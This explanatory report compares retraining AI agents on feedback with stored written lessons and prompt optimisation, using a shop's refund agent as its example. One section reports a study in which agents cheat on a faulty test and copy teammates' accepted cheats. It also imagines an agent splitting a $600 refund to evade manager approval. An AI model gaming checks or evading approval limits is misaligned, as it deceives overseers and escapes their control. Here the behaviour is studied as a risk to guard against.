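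Another judge, a separate model, read the simulated customers' reactions. In three of its five runs, it mistook polite remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" for signs of success. On the first night, the shopping models in those runs learned from failed attempts as if they had succeeded. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. Each model had only a few training examples that night, so one or two bad ones could make up most of them.

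Kongsilp then built a more careful judge that ignored reactions without a clear verdict. Four of the five runs with this judge reached 53 to 60 after two weeks but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. They fell even though at least 90% of their lessons were correct, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

Customer service was harder. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, customers can't see the shop's or airline's database, so they often thank the agent for something it hasn't done. The careful judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After retraining, the larger of the two models that Kongsilp tested solved 2% of airline tasks, down from 25%. A refund agent that learned from customers' thanks could get worse in the same way.

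Even correct lessons seemed to damage some skills. When the benchmark's own check selected only real successes for retraining, the larger model's overall success rate still fell from 23% to 13%. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, which supplied about three-quarters of the lessons. On phone-support tasks, which it never practised, the rate fell from 32% to 10%, and a poor signal can't explain that drop. The evidence is limited, because there were only three runs of each kind, the tests were small, and Kongsilp didn't run a model without retraining for comparison. But phone support got worse in all six runs with correct lessons, across both sizes of model.

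A poor signal is also harder to spot once it is in the weights. If ChatGPT's system prompt had included a line such as "agree with the user", someone at OpenAI could have objected to it, but the company had to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

### What retraining does better than stored notes

Retraining can teach skills that are hard to put into words. Cursor could tell Tab in its prompt to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%, but Tab would still have to estimate that chance from the code and the programmer's latest edits. Training on accepted and rejected suggestions gives it practice at making that estimate. The skill also takes up no space in the prompt, which matters for a model that handles over 400 million requests a day.

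Retraining on user feedback can also make a small model good enough to replace a large one. NVIDIA's internal assistant, which serves more than 30,000 employees, has to route each question to the right part of the system. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that a retrained model with 8 billion parameters took over this job from one with 70 billion, with 96% accuracy and a 70% improvement in response time. Airbnb saw a similar pattern when it trained other models on its data. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 0.37 to 0.64 on helpfulness, while one with 70 billion improved only from 0.63 to 0.64. A company that already uses a leading model might therefore gain much less from retraining.

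*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared changing an agent's weights with keeping its experience in the context. A model with 9 billion parameters worked through 109 tasks in four settings: a code project, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The researchers scored the model on each task before letting it learn from that task by reinforcement learning, by keeping transcripts of past attempts in its context, or by both.

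| How the agent learned | Average success |
|---|---|
| It didn't | 28.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The figures with past attempts come from the best of four methods for choosing which attempts to keep. Even the worst method reached 43.5% without retraining, well above reinforcement learning alone. This is good evidence for keeping experience outside the weights, at least for one fairly small model with a reliable grader. The agent kept whole transcripts rather than written corrections, so this wasn't a test of structured feedback.

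Agents with past attempts in context spent less time looking up things they already knew, but they also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. Reinforcement learning brought many of these checks back. Adding it to the best method of keeping past attempts raised the overall average by only 2.2 points, and each of the two averages has a standard error of at least one point. The improvement in checking is still interesting because an agent can copy a past solution from a transcript without learning when to check it.

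### What retraining costs

An agent can use a new note with its next customer, but retraining takes about five hours at Cursor, which has an enormous amount of data, and weeks at Airbnb. A shop with a few dozen corrections a month would have to either wait much longer to collect enough examples or risk a few bad ones having a large effect.

Retraining can also make a model forget. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites evidence that the more an update changes a model, the more the model forgets, and that *low-rank* updates, which train a small set of added numbers, change it less. The paper also found that a model may stop giving a fact it has learned even though its probabilities still show traces of it. Airbnb reduced forgetting by mixing old cases with new ones. Compared with training on new cases alone, this improved the relevance of the top eight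 documents by 8% on old cases and 4% on recent ones. *CLaaS* (2026) also reuses past experience when it updates agents already in use.

Changing an agent's prompt can cause forgetting, just as changing its weights can. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained a model on three unrelated tasks in turn, and an automatic prompt-rewriting method lost nearly all its gain on financial questions after moving on to biology. The only method to finish all three tasks at or above its starting scores changed the weights, using the model's previous version as a teacher. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing outdated facts, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards, so a shop using it to teach an agent a new refund window would have to be especially careful about the feedback it used.

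A correction can also spread beyond the case it came from. A customer who says a reply was too long might want shorter replies always, only about refunds, or only that day because they were in a hurry. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to work out when each lesson should apply, and treats some feedback as not justifying a lasting change. A written rule can include its limits, such as "for refunds under $50". With retraining, the model has to learn those limits from examples, and somebody has to test whether it did.

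For most businesses, the biggest obstacle to retraining is access to the model. A company that rents a model usually can't change its weights freely, and the supplier can withdraw it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, then reversed that decision in December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). A shop that lost access to its model could train another on its saved refund corrections, but it would have to pay for training and testing again.

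*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by extracting lessons from an agent's use, training them into the weights, and repeating the process with the improved model. If the shop kept those lessons in plain words, staff could read them before each round of training and delete any mistakes, such as a lesson to count the 30 days from the customer's first message instead of from delivery.

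## Feedback stored as written lessons

A shop that keeps its refund corrections in plain words can have the agent read them before each task instead of training them into a model. The idea goes back to *Reflexion*, a 2023 method by Shinn and colleagues, in which an agent writes a critique of its failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The worker-critic loop used on the Remote Labor Index does something similar within a single project. Newer methods keep the lessons for later tasks, so they also need ways to organise the lessons and stop a bad one from doing lasting harm.

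### How ACE builds a playbook

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a method that keeps an agent's lessons in a *playbook*, a list that becomes part of the agent's prompt. ACE splits the work between three roles. The main experiments used the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three.

1. The *Generator* attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and points out which entries helped and which misled it.
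2. The *Reflector* reads the trace and the result, and works out what went wrong or right and why.
3. The *Curator* turns these conclusions into a few short entries.

Ordinary code, not a language model, then adds the entries to the playbook. Each entry has an identifier, text describing, for example, a strategy or a common mistake, and two counters that record how often the Generator found it helpful or harmful. Another step removes entries that mean nearly the same thing as an existing one.

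Each update changes only a few entries. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way after seeing what can happen with an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which had the model rewrite its whole memory after every task. In one run on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60 and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had managed with no memory. One run doesn't show how often such a collapse happens, but the same thing can happen to a system prompt that a model tidies up every week.

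### Results with and without the right answers

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld and on two financial tasks. In FiNER, the model picks one of 139 labels for an item in a company's accounts. In Formula, it answers questions that need a calculation. The agent first built its playbook on training tasks. The Reflector was given the right answers in one version but not in another.

| Test | No playbook | ACE with answers | ACE without answers |
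|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| FiNER | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
| Formula | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |

On AppWorld, having the correct answers made little difference because the agent could see whether its code had run. On FiNER, where a wrong label looks much like a right one, nearly all of the gain disappeared without them. When ACE learned during the FiNER test itself without the answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%, lower than with no playbook. A refund agent is closer to FiNER, because a refund goes through whether or not it follows the policy.

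ACE can tolerate some bad lessons if most are good. In another FiNER experiment, Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to write harmful lessons at regular intervals. With one harmful update in five, accuracy was still 76.1%. It dropped below the no-playbook level only when every update was harmful.

A simpler version of ACE achieved most of the full method's gain on AppWorld. It had no separate Reflector and went through the training tasks only once, but it scored 55.1%, a gain of 12.7 points compared with 17 for the full method. A team could probably start with something much simpler than three roles.

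The same team also got gains with other models. GPT-5.1 improved from 54.2% to 65.8% on AppWorld's normal tasks when it learned as it worked, while the older Llama 3.3 gained only 2.4 points on FiNER. However, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reran ACE on FiNER and found that it did worse when MiniMax M2.1 wrote and filed the lessons. The playbook also outgrew the model's context window in the third of five planned passes. Zhang and colleagues had found that a weaker Reflector lowered the score by less than two points, so the choice of model may matter more than their results suggest.

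A long playbook also makes each query more expensive. On AppWorld, it more than doubled the input per query, from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. Caching can offset much of this. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from the cache, which cut the cost of the input by about 83%.

### One refund failure as a record, a rule and a test

The kettle refund on day 40 shows what a shop might store. The kettle arrived on 1 March. The customer first wrote on 16 March to ask about descaling it, and on 10 April asked for a refund because it had stopped working. The agent counted 25 days from the first message, decided that this was within the 30-day limit, and paid. A member of staff who reads the trace could fill in a record like this:

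| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What went wrong | The agent refunded an order 40 days after delivery |
| Where | It worked out the refund period just before calling the payment tool |
| Cause | It counted from the customer's first message |
| What should happen instead | Refuse the refund and offer a repair |
| Evidence | The trace, the delivery date in the order record, and the refund policy in force |
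| Version | Date, reviewer, model and prompt |

The agent doesn't need to read all of this before every refund, so the rule in its playbook can be much shorter: "Count the refund period from the delivery date in the order record, not from the customer's first message." The rule leaves out the 30 days so that it will still be right if the shop later cuts the period to 14 days.

A regression test should include the original failure and some requests that the agent ought to approve:

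| Delivered | First message | Refund requested | Days since delivery | Days since first message | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 16 March | 10 April | 40 | 25 | Refuse, offer repair |
| 1 March | 16 March | 25 March | 24 | 9 | Refund |
| 1 March | 24 February | 29 March | 28 | 33 | Refund |

In the last case, the customer wrote before delivery to ask where the kettle was, so an agent that counts from the first message will wrongly refuse. The two cases that should be approved also catch an agent that has learned to refuse everything or does nothing. Under a 14-day policy, the rule could stay the same, but the test would need new dates because the correct answer in all three cases would be a refusal.

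One successful run isn't enough to show that the rule works. Suppose the agent made this mistake in 30% of attempts before the rule was added. Without any improvement, it would still get all ten of ten attempts right about 3% of the time (0.7^10). Running each case ten times with the rule and ten times without it would be a reasonable check for a mistake this common, but a rarer mistake would need more runs. The shop should also rerun its other tests, in case the rule confuses the agent in other situations, such as when an order arrived in two parcels.

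If the shop later has the refund tool calculate the date, it can delete the rule and keep the test.

### Rewriting the prompt automatically

ACE adds entries to a list. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, instead have a model rewrite the agent's instructions, which automates what people do when they re-prompt by hand. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and improves them in rounds:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few training tasks.
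2. A language model reads the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and proposes a new version.
3. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set.
4. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on that set.

In the first step, GEPA favors prompts that score highest in the pool on at least one validation task, even if their average score is low. This stops it from repeatedly refining a single prompt that did well early. On four tasks it gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 when it always worked on the prompt with the highest average score.

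Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Reinforcement learning got 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
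| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private data private) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks with far fewer attempts, most of which were used to score prompts. It needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best prompts. A business with a few hundred reviewed cases can realistically manage that many, but usually not 24,000.

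However, GEPA used error messages and explanations, while reinforcement learning got only a single number for each attempt, so some or all of GEPA's advantage may come from this extra information. Reinforcement learning also did better than GEPA on AIME, where a better general instruction may not help much with a hard problem.

A business can also reuse its prompts with another model. Prompts that GEPA generated for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0.

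In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a prompt written by hand raised it by 2 points, which could have been chance. Part of GEPA's gain came from telling the model to give only the final answer, in the same form as the answer key, for example as an exact value instead of a decimal. This is useful if a program reads the answers, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

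In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent on hard tasks in a computer terminal. GEPA raised the agent's success rate on the first set of tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. After the researchers added new tasks, the improved agent solved 54.5% of the combined set, compared with 56.8% for the original agent.

The percentages fit 22 tasks with two attempts each, so the improved agent was behind by one attempt. The prompt is better evidence of a problem, because it had grown from 5 lines to 103, arranged as lessons named after particular tasks, and some lines contained details that applied only to those tasks. After a second round of GEPA, the success rate was 72.7% and the prompt was 195 lines long.

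The best method, which finished at 77.3%, rejected any change that broke something the agent could already do. The researchers work for the company that developed it, and the set is small. Still, rerunning old tests before accepting a new lesson takes little work, and a careful shop would do it with the kettle rule anyway.

### Code reviewers that learn from developers

Several companies already store lessons for coding agents in live use. GitHub (2026) has its Copilot agents save facts about a project, each with a subject, the lines of code that support it, and a reason for remembering it. In one example, an agent reviewing a pull request notices that three files must contain the same version number. If someone later updates the number in only one file, the agent can point out the other two.

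Before using a stored fact, the agent opens the lines of code the fact refers to. If the code no longer supports the fact, the agent is supposed to save a corrected version. If the fact is still right and useful, the agent saves it again, which renews its date. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), stored facts expire after 28 days. GitHub explains in its documentation that a project's owners can also read and delete the facts stored for it.

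GitHub measured the effect on real users with an A/B test. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memories and 83% when it didn't. For comments by the reviewing agent, positive feedback was 77% with memories and 75% without. These are the company's own figures, and a merge doesn't prove that the code is good, but this is some of the best evidence that stored lessons help outside a benchmark. The evidence is for a fairly specific kind of lesson, facts about code that can be checked in seconds by looking at the code, which isn't possible for a note such as "be more flexible with loyal customers".

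Cursor's code reviewer, Bugbot, learns more directly from people's reactions. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that it uses downvotes on its comments, replies that explain what was wrong, and problems it missed that human reviewers found. Bugbot turns these into candidate rules and checks how they fit new pull requests. Rules with enough support become active, and Bugbot can switch them off if they keep getting bad reactions.

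More than 110,000 projects had turned this feature on and produced more than 44,000 rules. That is about 0.4 rules per project, so most projects probably had none yet. Zhao also reports that developers had gone from fixing 52% of Bugbot's findings to fixing 78%, but he credits earlier offline experiments for that rise and gives no figure for the effect of the learned rules.

A third system, described in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), keeps more by turning every review comment the team accepts into a permanent rule. Automatic checks maintain the rule set as it grows. No accepted correction gets lost, but a reviewer's comment about one file may be bad advice for the next. *RIZZ* (2026) deals with this by keeping separate playbooks for different kinds of task and making a rule general only after it has helped in several of them. The kettle rule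 needs such a limit too, because counting from delivery is right for refunds, but the manufacturer's warranty might start on the day of purchase.

Irrelevant rules may also do harm, because the model won't necessarily ignore them. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse to search for a prompt that would make GPT-5 mini worse at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The search found one that mixed in trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and the model's success rate fell from 76% to 10%. An ordinary list of old rules would do much less damage than text chosen to be as harmful as possible.

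### Memory systems and user feedback

Code review gives an agent unusually good feedback, because developers often explain their objections. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether memory systems can learn from users across a wider range of work, including legal, academic and creative writing. A language model played the users, commenting on the answers and sometimes pressing "like" or "copy". The systems then tried new tasks of the same kinds.

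Three well-known memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, didn't consistently beat plain retrieval, which stores old conversations and searches them for relevant passages. On tasks with a short request and a long answer, the model did better with no memory than with any of the memory systems. Ai and colleagues think these systems treat feedback as facts to look up, when it is advice on how to do the work. For example, a model could retrieve the fact that a customer complained about a refund on 10 April and still count the days incorrectly.

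The users were simulated, although people found it hard to tell their comments from human ones, and most of the tests used a small model. ACE wasn't tested. We can therefore learn little from the results about carefully written rules, but they are a good reason not to assume that buying a memory product will make an agent learn from its customers. Plain search over past cases is a sensible first step.

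### How a stored mistake comes back

An agent that learns from its past work can also learn its own mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent that imitates similar cases from its memory copies an error from one of them, saves the result as another case, and later copies that. When the researchers added errors to a driving agent's memory, its performance dropped quickly within 500 runs.

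Deleting a faulty rule may not be enough, because, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, the rule leaves traces behind. Suppose the refund agent writes itself a rule to count from the first message and pays twenty late refunds before someone deletes the rule. The next time the agent looks through its past cases for lessons, it finds twenty happy customers and may well write the same rule again.

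The researchers tested a simple precaution in which the agent kept records of its past attempts, used the relevant ones to write advice for each new task, and then discarded the advice. They compared this with a version that saved the advice for later tasks.

| Model and task | Advice thrown away | Advice saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
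| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the advice worked better than saving it every time, especially for the weaker model, though saved advice was still better than none. Across nine combinations of model and task, an agent without any memory succeeded about 41% of the time, one that kept only its own rules 49.0%, Reflexion 52.9%, and the version that discarded its advice 59.9%.

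Nobody reviewed or tested these rules before the agents used them, so the experiment is a warning about agents that write their own rules unsupervised. It doesn't show that a rule checked by staff would do harm. The experiment also suggests that the record is more valuable than the rule, because the shop can write a better rule from the record of the kettle refund but can't recover the facts from a bad rule.

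### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Records that several agents read carry a different risk. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

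In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows the next agent code that passes the test. The timing of a warning also mattered. After an honest teammate posted one, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already recorded as accepted.

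These figures come mainly from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and one kind of task. Other OpenAI models and two open models also copied cheats, some less often. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A business could therefore reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully, as long as it tests the model in a setting where it can see other agents' work.

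Written notes passed on much less of the cheating than a full conversation history. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%).

This complicates the advice to keep full records. Suppose refunds over $500 need a manager's approval, and one agent discovers that it can pay $600 as two refunds of $300. If the shop's other agents can read that case and it is marked "resolved", they may do the same. The shop can avoid this by keeping the full records for its staff and showing the agents only the rules and cases that someone has reviewed. Vaid suggests testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading. Nobody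 knows yet whether it does, but there is little reason to leave the cheat where other agents can find it.

### When a written lesson is the right remedy

Written lessons work best for a mistake that someone can explain in a sentence or two and check with a test. They suit facts and procedures that the model couldn't have known, such as the shop's way of counting days. They will usually be a better first choice than retraining for a business that has only dozens or hundreds of corrections, or that rents its model. GEPA's results and the earlier comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues support this.

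Retraining is still the better choice for skills like Cursor Tab's, or for getting a small, cheap model to do one job. Where retraining and written lessons are both practical, nobody knows which works better, because none of these studies tried both with the same written diagnoses.

Stored lessons differ less clearly from ordinary re-prompting. Editing the prompt is fine for a single clear problem. In Project Vend, a prompt line that made the agent research prices before quoting them seems to have helped a lot. Storing lessons as separate entries becomes useful when several people write many corrections and someone later has to find out why one was added and whether it still helps.

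Neither kind of text is reliable enough for a rule the agent must never break. For example, if refunds over $500 need approval, the payment tool should enforce that. If nobody can tell whether the agent was right, storing nothing is better than letting the agent guess at a lesson.

### Testing, dating and removing entries

A new entry should start as a candidate, as in Bugbot. The shop runs the case that led to the entry with and without it, then reruns its other tests. It activates the entry only if the result for that case improves and the other results don't get worse. ACE's counters can help find entries to review, but they record what the agent thought had helped, and an agent that counts days wrongly may also be wrong about which entries are useful.

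Each entry should carry its date, its author, the record it came from, and the model and policy it was written for. A fixed expiry period like Copilot's 28 days makes sense for code, which changes often, especially since using a fact renews it. It would work badly for a rule about Christmas returns, which would expire long before the next Christmas. A shop could instead review entries whenever something they depend on changes, so that after a change to the refund policy, for example, staff would check every entry that cites it.

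A new model is another reason to review the entries. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it told users that prompts and skills written for earlier models were often too prescriptive, and recommended removing them if the new model did better without them. Anthropic gave no figures with this advice, but one instruction can make a capable model worse, as happened with its own line limiting the length of Claude Code's replies. The shop can find harmful entries by ablation, as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's prompt. With 40 entries, three cases per entry and ten runs per case, that takes 1,200 runs, which a program can do overnight.

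When staff remove a faulty entry, they should also remove the cases it influenced from the agent's searchable memory, or the agent may learn the mistake again. They can only identify those cases if each trace lists the entries that were in the prompt. They should keep the regression test after removing the entry. If the next model starts counting from the customer's first message again, the shop will see the error in the test results before it affects another return.
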